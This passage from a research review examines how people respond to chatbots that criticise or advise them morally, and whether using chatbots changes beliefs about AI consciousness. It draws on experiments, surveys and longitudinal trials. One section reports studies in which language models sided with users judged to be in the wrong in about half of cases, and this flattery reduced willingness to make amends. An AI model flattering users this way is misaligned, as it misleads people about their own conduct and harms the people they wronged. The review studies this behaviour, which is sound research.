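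### Standing to blame

Suppose the tenant privately agrees that her message was unfair but asks what business a chatbot has telling her so. She is denying that the chatbot has what philosophers call standing to blame, which requires more than being right. A notorious liar may be right that his friend has lied, but the friend can reasonably refuse a lecture from him. A couple can also tell a stranger on a train to mind his own business, even if he is right about their marriage.

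The tenant could say that the chatbot has no stake, since it neither pays nor collects rent. She could say that it is not vulnerable, because it will never face eviction and she cannot shame it if it lies to her. She could also say that it does not belong to the community whose rules it cites, because nobody can hold it to a promise or refuse to speak to it until it makes amends. She could even accuse it of hypocrisy if it invents sources and then lectures people on honesty.

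Williams (2023) argues in *Rage Against the Machine* that when people get angry with ChatGPT, their anger does not amount to holding it responsible. To take part in moral relationships, a machine would have to understand moral norms, reason with people about them and help to shape them, and Williams thinks ChatGPT can only play-act at this. Williams is writing about people blaming machines, but the argument seems to apply to machines blaming people too, because it would be odd if something that nobody could properly blame were entitled to blame others.

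Chatbots have become much better at moral argument since 2023, so the claim that they cannot reason with people is now weaker. Williams also mentions their lack of "embodied experience" (life in a body), which better arguments do not change.

Objections to a critic's standing are reasons to reject blame, but they don't change the facts. If a landlord is relying on the rent, his tenant has a reason not to deceive him, whoever points it out. A critic can get standing from a role without having a stake in the outcome, as a football referee does. Someone who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" has invited an answer, so it is hard for them to object afterwards that the chatbot had no business judging them.

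### The objections people raise

People who have reservations about a machine that criticizes others usually raise practical questions rather than philosophical ones. Mott and colleagues asked 200 participants what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in a real workplace. About 75 wanted to know how it worked, for example whether it chose its replies from a database or learned from its users. Around 65 asked about the circumstances, such as whether Riley had done this sort of thing before.

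Many of the other answers were about power. About 20 people worried about the data the robot collected, including whether it would report Riley to a supervisor. Seventeen raised its ability to enforce its designers' norms, 16 asked about its authority over the workers, and about 15 asked about its creators' values and biases. These worries do not depend on what the robot can feel, since a robot that reports to the boss is a threat whether or not it has feelings. One participant complained that the robot's replies missed "the correct emotional response". However, the question asked for missing context, so it may not have prompted people to mention a lack of feeling.

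In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants commented on a chatbot that had challenged their own decisions. One found it "strange" that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote. Another complained that it was not doing what it was asked to do. Others called it "snarky" or "rude", or found it too comical to take seriously. Some participants felt guilty, which suggests that the criticism affected them, but for some of them the guilt led to discomfort rather than reflection.

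A smaller group disliked the chatbot's human manner. One of them was annoyed that it was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion" when it could have offered useful information. This person wanted the chatbot to stop acting as if it had feelings, but did not reject its criticism on the grounds that it had none.

By contrast, many of Nyilasy and colleagues' participants thought that a human should make moral decisions because morality is emotional, subjective or complex. People may object to a machine's lack of feelings mainly when it makes the decision, and to its tone or its owners when it only criticises. The studies used different questions and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

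### Inspectors without ulterior motives

An AI's lack of feeling can even be an advantage when it criticises people. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' research were more open to an AI that enforces existing moral rules, which the researchers call a moral compliance agent, than to one that decides what the rules should be. They also mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives more often when it had the enforcing role.

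An ulterior motive usually involves wanting something, such as a bonus or a colleague's approval. People who believe that an AI wants nothing can conclude that it has no reason to overlook a breach or invent one. The tenant might suspect that her sister criticises her because of an old grudge, but she has no such reason to suspect a chatbot. Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived motives but not perceived feelings, so the connection between the two is an inference, though a natural one.

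The preference for AI inspectors appeared with several products. In one study, 259 people read about an athletic shoe company that had either an AI or an executive check its suppliers. Their willingness to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. Among 396 Australian students, the AI's lead was 0.50 points for milk and 0.38 for T-shirts.

A further study, with 601 people, tried to test the explanation that people prefer an AI inspector because they think its motives are clean. Some participants learned that the inspector, whether AI or human, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If the explanation were right, this should have removed the AI's advantage, but the AI led by 0.30 points among people who had learned this and by 0.32 among those who had not.

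The result does not refute the explanation, because participants still suspected the disgraced AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected the disgraced human (4.84 versus 5.34). The researchers had tried to make the two equally suspect, and they interpret their failure as a sign of how deeply people believe that humans act from self-interest. Because the attempt failed, the main support for the explanation is still a correlation between perceived motives and people's opinion of the company.

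The participants in these studies were potential customers, who lose nothing when an inspector is strict. An employee whose shortcut the AI reports may value its impartiality less. An AI with no interests of its own can also serve the interests of a company, as Mott and colleagues' participants noticed when they asked about the robot's creators. The tenant may trust a chatbot not to hold a grudge but still suspect the developer of protecting its own reputation.

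AI involvement also seems to soften criticism between people. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports two studies of messages labelled as written with AI help. Readers treated these messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, so cold messages hurt the sender's image less and warm ones improved it less. Criticism from a chatbot might likewise sting less and be easier to dismiss, because nobody seems to be looking down on the reader.

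### Warm or competent?

Zhang and Zhao tested whether a moral advisor should sound kind or capable. According to Dolan, 447 people in China spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot about stress. One version was warm, with expressions of care and emojis, and the other was formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma that involved either a risk of death or only nonlethal harm. The chatbot recommended either accepting some harm for a better overall result or refusing to cause harm.

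In the milder dilemmas, people generally trusted the warm chatbot more and thought it more capable of moral emotions such as concern. In the life-and-death dilemmas, they saw more agency and moral emotion in the competent chatbot, particularly when it recommended the trade-off. Zhang's explanation is that people read warmth as a sign of good intentions when little is at stake, but expect careful reasoning when a decision could cost a life.

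Participants also saw slightly more moral emotion in the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Myers and Everett's participants tended to distrust advisors who did this. Zhang suggests that people may have heard concern for the larger group in the chatbot's answer rather than cold calculation. Both findings could be right, because people can see concern in an advisor without trusting it.

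If the pattern extends to warnings and criticism, a chatbot should sound friendly when it tells someone that a joke was unkind, and sober when it tells someone not to drive home drunk. But Zhang and Zhao's chatbot judged a dilemma, not the participant, and people may want something different from a chatbot that criticizes their own conduct.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates the tone of a criticism from its verdict. Receptive language shows that the speaker has taken the other person's view seriously, as in "I can see why you were angry, but you shouldn't have read her messages." The researchers had language models write more receptive versions of 50 human and 50 AI replies that told someone they were in the wrong. The new versions kept the verdict and were almost the same length. The paper concludes from people's comparisons of the two versions that they value receptiveness.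 A chatbot can therefore make criticism more welcome without taking it back, although welcome criticism does not necessarily lead to an apology.

### Disliking criticism or disliking the critic

People might reject an AI's pushback because it comes from an AI, or because they dislike hearing that they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The models were tested in 2025 and newer ones may differ, but users of that generation of models often escaped criticism that strangers online would have given them.

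In one experiment, 801 Americans imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts. Each read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The researchers attributed it to another person for some participants and to an AI for others, although an AI had generated every reply. The estimated differences, on scales with a maximum of 7, were as follows:

| Measure | Reply that took their side, compared with criticism | Human label, compared with AI label |
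|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.55 | No significant difference |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | No significant difference |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the advisor's morality | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

Participants judged the advisor less favorably when it was labeled an AI, but the label did not noticeably change how they judged themselves or significantly change how much the criticism affected that judgment. Much of the resistance to pushback is therefore explained by a dislike of being contradicted, which people also feel toward human critics. The label had its largest effect on trust in the advisor's morality, as one would expect if people doubt an AI's moral standing in particular.

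Participants who considered their advisor more objective were also more affected by which side it took. An AI's reputation for impartiality, which makes people welcome it as an inspector, could therefore give more weight to both its criticism and its flattery.

Another experiment, with 804 people, compared a friendly, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Friendliness increased trust in the AI's morality more when the AI criticised participants than when it agreed with them, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

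In the third experiment of a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about a point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher.

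The 0.46 increase was about 9 per cent, which implies that the disapproving version scored roughly 5 out of 7 (0.46 / 0.09 ≈ 5.1). Participants preferred approval, but they still thought fairly well of a chatbot instructed to condemn them whatever they had done. However, they were paid and had agreed to finish the conversation, while an ordinary user can leave after the first criticism.

#### A better human comparison

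None of these experiments included a neutral reply, so they cannot show how much of each difference came from criticism and how much from flattery. The experiment about real conflicts had no human critic either. A better test would ask people about something they had actually done, and give them a neutral or a critical reply from an AI or a human. The important figure would then be:

D = (N₁ − C₁) − (N₂ − C₂)

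Researchers could test whether people object specifically to criticism from an AI by measuring how much lower average trust in an AI advisor is after criticism than after a neutral reply, then comparing that drop with the drop for a human advisor. Suppose criticism lowers trust in the AI from 5 to 4 and trust in the human from 6 to 5. The drops are equal, so people trust the AI less throughout but don't lose more trust in it for criticising them. If trust in the AI fell to 3 instead, the extra one-point drop would reflect a specific objection to criticism from an AI. Researchers could make the same comparison for willingness to apologise. They would need to choose the neutral reply carefully, because Cheng and colleagues noticed that people often took neutral replies as approval.

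Which human the AI is compared with also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared it with an unnamed person, who had no more stake in the conflict than the AI did. A friend has a stake, and a professional mediator has a role that entitles her to comment. If people dismiss an AI because it has no stake, they should also dismiss a stranger and listen more to a friend. If they dismiss it because they believe it cannot feel, they should listen more to the stranger than to the AI, and the difference should be greatest among people who see the least feeling in AI. To test this, researchers would have to measure those beliefs before the criticism and then record whether people actually apologised.

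## Are beliefs about machine minds changing as people use chatbots more?

Most of the studies described so far measured people's beliefs about machines only once, and some predate ChatGPT. Daily use has since become common. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. If regular use changes how much feeling or intelligence people see in chatbots, findings about how they take a chatbot's advice or criticism could soon be out of date.

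A real change in beliefs is hard to distinguish from other causes of the same survey results. If people who talk to a chatbot every day credit it with more feeling than people who rarely do, the conversations may have changed their minds, or people who already saw it as a companion may talk to it more. If average ratings are higher this year than last year, people may have changed their view of chatbots, the chatbots may have become friendlier while people judged them by the same standard, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

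The second possibility, that believers use chatbots more, can create a strong link between use and belief. For example, 100 people might try a companion app, and 20 of them might feel from the start that it has a mind. If ten of those 20 and ten of the other 80 keep using it, a later survey would find that half of the app's users see a mind in it, compared with one in eight of the people who gave it up, even though nobody had changed their opinion.

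### Two surveys 13 months apart

In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (clearly has no conscious experience) to 100 (clearly does). The following summer, Colombatto and colleagues put the same question to the participants in their advice-taking experiment.

| | July 2023 | July and August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
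| Participants | 300 | 410 |
| Gave the lowest possible score | 33% | 43% |
| Average score | 25.6 | 21.5 |

The 2023 result became well known in the form reported by the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), that two-thirds of people think ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness. That figure includes everyone who gave a score above 1. Many of those scores were probably very low, since half the participants in 2024 gave 6 or less. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) summarises other polls as showing that most people do not believe current AI has subjective experience. Someone who scores ChatGPT at 4 out of 100 could count as a believer in one survey and a disbeliever in another, so only surveys that use the same wording can show a trend.

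These two did use the same wording, and people saw less consciousness in 2024, but Colombatto and colleagues suspect the samples differed. They point out that heavier users of ChatGPT saw more consciousness in it in 2023, and that in an experiment people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing a few of its answers. If use strengthens such beliefs, growing use should have raised the ratings.

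Chance alone could just about explain the lower average. The drop was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the 2023 scores were as widely spread as the 2024 scores. Chance is less likely to explain the rise in the share who gave the lowest score, which was 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7.

The 2024 study included the advice-taking task, which the 2023 survey did not. Colombatto and colleagues checked whether the task could have lowered the ratings, and it seems not to have. Participants who did the task first gave ChatGPT an average rating of 24.2, while those who rated it first gave 18.7, though a Bayesian analysis did not support a real difference. Those who rated ChatGPT first are the closest match to the 2023 sample because they had not yet done the task, and their average was further from the 2023 figure.

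The task may also have affected the comparison by determining who was counted. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed too many attention checks during the task, and the 2023 survey could not screen people this way. Inattentive people may be less likely to choose the very end of a scale. If all 82 had been included and none had given the lowest score, the share giving that score would have been 175 out of 492, or 36 per cent, close to the 2023 figure. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows that a difference in screening could account for much of the apparent change.

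### Which users see more consciousness?

The argument that growing use should have raised the ratings is weaker than it looks, because the link between use and belief had changed by 2024. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that in 2023, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more likely they were to attribute some consciousness to it. In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" (companion apps such as Replika and Character AI). Participants answered separately for each on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day.

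People who used companion apps more often rated ChatGPT's consciousness higher, by about 4.5 points for each step up in frequency of use. Someone who used companion apps several times a day would therefore rate ChatGPT's consciousness about 31 points higher than someone who had never used one. For ordinary chatbots, each step was associated with a rating only 0.3 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval −1.0 to 1.6).

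The 2023 and 2024 results may not conflict. The 2024 analysis considered all three kinds of product together, so its figure for chatbots compares people who used companion apps equally often. Some heavy ChatGPT users in 2023 may also have used companion apps, which could explain the link found that year.

Participants rated ChatGPT, not their companion apps. Perhaps using Replika changes how people see other chatbots, or perhaps people who readily see minds in machines are more likely to download Replika. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Companion app users also took less of the advice attributed to ChatGPT, so they were not more deferential to AI in general.

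### Three answers, five minutes of video and a news story

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who sees what. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about agency and experience before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to their own ability to act and to feel, but saw both abilities as less uniquely human. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work by the same researchers in which three answers from ChatGPT were enough to make people attribute more mental capacities to it.

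These results could have opposite effects on how people respond to moral advice from AI. If people see feeling as less uniquely human, they may be less sure that an AI lacks it. But if talking to a machine also makes people more aware of their own feelings, the gap between themselves and the machine may seem as wide as before. Effects measured right after a few answers may also fade as the novelty wears off.

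What people hear about AI can also affect their beliefs, even if they never use it. In the video experiment by Chen and colleagues, run in November 2024, people who watched a video presenting language models as companions attributed more mental capacities to them. The researchers found the same effect in a new group of 604 people nine months later, though the available models had changed by then. The videos lasted less than five minutes, so it seems fairly easy to get people to attribute more mental capacities to AI.

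These beliefs may be harder to lower. The videos that presented language models as machines or tools did not change how much people thought the models could think or feel. Ratings of feeling may not have fallen because they were already near the bottom of the scale. But ratings of thinking were around the middle, so they had room to fall, and an explanation of how the models produce text still did not reduce them. Knowing how a chess computer works doesn't stop people from saying that it is thinking about its next move, and the same may be true of language models.

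Stone tested a subtler message, a news story that described AI with either humanlike or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities participants attributed to language models. The companion video, by contrast, told viewers outright that the models could have intentions. A journalist who writes that a chatbot "thinks" may therefore have little influence on these beliefs, while a company that markets its chatbot as a friend may have more.

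### Weeks of conversation

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to find out whether using chatbots changes their beliefs, and a few have now done so for days or weeks.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They measured anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to nonhuman things, by combining ratings of experience, agency, consciousness and general human-likeness. The agency questions included whether Replika could act morally or immorally.

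Participants gave these ratings on days 7, 14 and 21, but not on the first day, because they had not yet used Replika. So the trial cannot show how their view of it changed during the first week, when change might be fastest, and Guingrich and Graziano do not report whether the ratings rose or fell after that. They focused on who anthropomorphised the chatbot. People who wanted company or support on the first day later saw more human qualities in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). People who already believed that AI has agency, or already felt positive about it, also anthropomorphised Replika more.

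These findings make it more plausible that the link between companion apps and perceived consciousness arises partly because believers are more likely to use the apps, since participants' existing characteristics predicted what they saw in the chatbot. Such self-selection could also occur after people try an app. In a follow-up four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 people who replied from the Replika group had kept using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word game group. If the 14 were mostly people who had seen a mind in Replika, a survey of its remaining users would exaggerate the effect of using it. Guingrich and Graziano did not test whether they were.

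People also bring impressions of one chatbot to the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion started talking to a new one and at first saw it much as they saw their own. In the second week, their views of the two differed more on 16 of 22 measures. A first-day rating may therefore reflect the last chatbot someone used more than the one they are rating.

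In a smaller experiment, the same 52 people spent several days having friendly conversations with AI and several days keeping a journal. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* reports that participants rated AI chatbots as slightly more alive after the conversations (3.28 compared with 3.00) but not significantly more humanlike (3.20 compared with 2.98). The two differences are so close in size that the experiment gives little reason to think only one is real.

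#### A friendly chatbot and a distant one

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same language model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They did this by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that changes the model's internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in the user as a friend might.

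After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions scored 11.0 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on how conscious AI seems when they interact with it. They scored 4.9 points higher on whether AI really is conscious, a measure that also covered emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. The gap between the two results suggests that many people can have a strong impression of a mind without being persuaded that one exists.

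In a parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to one of the versions only once. A month later, belief that AI is conscious did not differ significantly between people who had talked to the warm version and those who had talked to the cold one (0.9 points). Jacobs and colleagues found an effect after only a few answers, but they measured it immediately. A single conversation may shift beliefs briefly, but it may take repeated conversations for the shift to last.

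The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that conversations with a chatbot can change what people believe about AI in general, because it randomly assigned people to different versions. But it does not show that using chatbots raises belief in AI minds, because it compared warm chatbots with cold ones and analysed only the beliefs people held at the end of the month. Warm chatbots may have raised belief, cold ones may have lowered it, or both.

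The trial tracked one measure, "perceived understanding," from week to week. Participants reported how far they felt connected to the chatbot and understood by it, and whether it seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings. Their scores fell by about 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. A chatbot may seem less perceptive after three weeks of similar replies. So people can become less impressed by a chatbot's grasp of their feelings even as it makes them more open to the idea that AI is conscious.

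#### Five days of advice

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to tracking acceptance of an AI's value judgments. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days about topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. Advice on whether to forgive a sister or stop lending money to a friend involves judgments about what people owe each other, although they did not present it as moral advice.

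Participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the days went by, and felt closer to it. They also reported taking more of its advice, though the increase was small, about 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change.

By the end, participants were also readier to say that it is acceptable for people in general to turn to chatbots:

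| Acceptable for people to | Average change over the study |
|---|---|
| Seek advice from chatbots | +0.17 |
| Seek care from chatbots | +0.45 |
| Seek friendship from chatbots | +0.47 |
| Share intimate information with AI | +0.74 |

Acceptance of chatbot advice rose least, possibly because more people already accepted it at the start. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed without one. People who are paid to ask a chatbot for advice every day may also come to see this as normal because researchers have treated it that way. About 10 per cent of those who completed the first session did not finish the study, perhaps including some who disliked it.

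Akbulut and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot that had information about them, from either a survey or earlier conversations. These participants took up less advice on the first day than people with an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the study they were less inclined to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

The researchers did not ask what participants thought the chatbot could feel, so their closest measure of mind perception is perceived competence, which rose. Advice-taking also rose, and people who see more intelligence in ChatGPT tend to take more of its advice. But the two may have risen together for other reasons, such as participants learning to ask better questions.

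### Friendlier models

Chatbots have changed while people have been getting used to them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model rate, from 1 to 10, how much each one seemed to seek a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own chatbot with the steering vector added at a strength of 0.28, where 1 gave the warmest version in the trial.

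*AI models as consciousness attributors* cites an earlier survey, which found that people see consciousness in a chatbot's words mainly when it reflects on its own thinking or expresses emotion, and less because it seems knowledgeable. Developers decide how much their models do either, so ratings of AI minds could rise even if people's standards stayed the same. The same cue also made some people see more consciousness and others less, so a warmer model could divide opinion without changing the average much.

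The trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect on belief. Belief that AI is conscious differed by 4.9 points out of 100 between the warm and cold versions. If the five versions were evenly spaced, the warm ones were on average 1.5 steps of the vector away from the cold ones, which gives about 3.3 points per step. Adding 0.28 of a step would then raise belief by about 1 point after a month of use. The growth in warmth up to 2025 may therefore have changed what people believe only slightly, though years of use could do more than a month. The effect on how conscious AI seems would probably be larger.

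### Asking the public again

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to animals and AI, has run the longest series of surveys on the subject. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presents the first results, from nationally representative samples of Americans. Perceptions of mind in AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, according to the institute's *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). The institute ran another wave in 2025, but the summary does not include the results.

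ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, which makes the rise harder to interpret. The questions refer to robots and AIs in general, so many people may have pictured a robot vacuum or a film robot in 2021 and a chatbot that could write poems in 2023. They may have credited AI with more mind because they were thinking of a different machine, without changing their view of the machines they already knew.

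The 2024 wave shows how much the choice of sample matters. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to two groups in November and December of that year. The polling firm Ipsos recruited 1,099 people to match the American population, including its education and income. The other 1,510 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay and which supplied many of the participants in research on AI minds. Asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, they answered as follows:

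| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 11% |
| No | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |

The share who said no differed by 19 percentage points between two samples questioned at the same time, which is more than the 10-point change between 2023 and 2024 in the share who saw no consciousness in ChatGPT. Two samples from the same source would probably differ less, but Colombatto and colleagues had reason to be cautious.

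The Prolific group also saw less mind in AI overall than the Ipsos group (40.6 compared with 45.6), although its members had much more contact with AI. Sixty-four per cent of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the Ipsos group. Within the survey, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, so the Prolific group should have scored higher. Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap by age, income, politics or experience of AI. Researchers therefore cannot correct a Prolific sample just by adjusting for how much its members use AI.

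#### From search engine to friend

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." instead of using rating scales. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers from different people over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Comparisons with a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while those with a computer or search engine became less common.

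The researchers also scored every answer by computer. To measure anthropomorphism, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "he is a teacher" sounds natural, but "he is a calculator" does not. The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. The metaphors also became 41 per cent warmer, measured by how close they were in meaning to words such as "friendly", while their competence scores fell by 8 per cent.

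This rise covers almost the same months as the apparent fall in ChatGPT's perceived consciousness. People may well have started describing AI in more human terms without thinking it more conscious, because most of the metaphors refer to roles. Someone can call a chatbot an assistant simply because it drafts letters. One participant compared AI to a "genius friend" without much emotional capacity, which still counts as a humanlike metaphor.

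Cheng and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, but they checked that the monthly samples matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. A change in the mix of participants is therefore a less likely explanation for their trends than for the results of the two ChatGPT surveys, though the Sentience Institute's comparison shows that matching does not remove every difference. The trends are also based on only 12 monthly averages.

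### Younger people see less

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults a mock language model. Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, rated it as less humanlike, conscious and competent than older generations did. They also trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. This is the opposite of what might be expected of the youngest adults if using chatbots made people see more mind in them.

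All generations anthropomorphised the system more when it spoke its answers aloud as well as displaying them. Whether it called itself "I" or "the system" made no consistent difference. Adding voice to a newer product could therefore also raise ratings without any change in users' general beliefs, while removing the word "I" from a chatbot's replies would probably have little effect.

The age difference also appears in the metaphors. Older Americans were more likely to anthropomorphise AI and tended to trust it more. At least in Britain, young people's lower tendency to attribute a mind to chatbots is not explained by their avoiding them. In the opening survey of Kirk and colleagues' trial, the odds of having used AI for company or emotional support fell by about 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had less than half the odds of a 20-year-old (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

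Familiarity may have made young people more sceptical, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish this. They may instead be sceptical because they grew up with more warnings about technology, or because people their age are always harder to impress. If the scepticism is specific to this generation, average belief in AI minds will fall as its members replace older people, even if no individual changes their mind. If they are sceptical because they are young, they will become less so as they age.

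### Moral expectations over time

None of these repeated surveys tracked whether people expect AI to be utilitarian. Myers and Everett measured how surprising people found an AI's advice and which advisor they took for an AI, but each study measured this at only one point in time. Comparing their results with Malle's first robot experiment, from 2015, would not reveal a trend because the machines, dilemmas and questions were all different.

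The expectation that machines are calculating could well be weakening. People who use chatbots have probably seen them decline requests and recommend caution, which fits the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found. But few people ask a chatbot whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others, so the image of the calculating machine from films and novels may survive regardless of what chatbots do.

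Little research has tracked acceptance of AI value judgments over time either. The six indices that Pauketat and colleagues compared cover perceived mind, moral concern for AI, how people should treat it, caution, activism and perceived threat. They measure whether people think an AI deserves moral consideration, but not whether people would heed its moral opinion. Akbulut and colleagues tracked people's use of advice, but only for five days, and did not study refusals or criticism. The Japanese experiment with counterarguments considered earlier use of language models, but it compared different people, so it cannot show how one person changes with continued chatbot use.

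Researchers could start tracking both at little cost by showing Myers and Everett's four advisors to the same panel every year and asking which one is the AI. Because the advisors' answers are fixed, newer models could affect the result only by changing what people expect.

To measure acceptance, the panel could rate the same saved refusal or criticism from 2026 each year, along with one that a current model gives to the same request. Suppose the saved refusal scores 3 out of 7 for acceptability in 2026 and 4 in 2028, while a 2028 model's refusal scores 5. One point of the two-point rise would come from people becoming more accepting of the same words, and the other from the newer model's wording.
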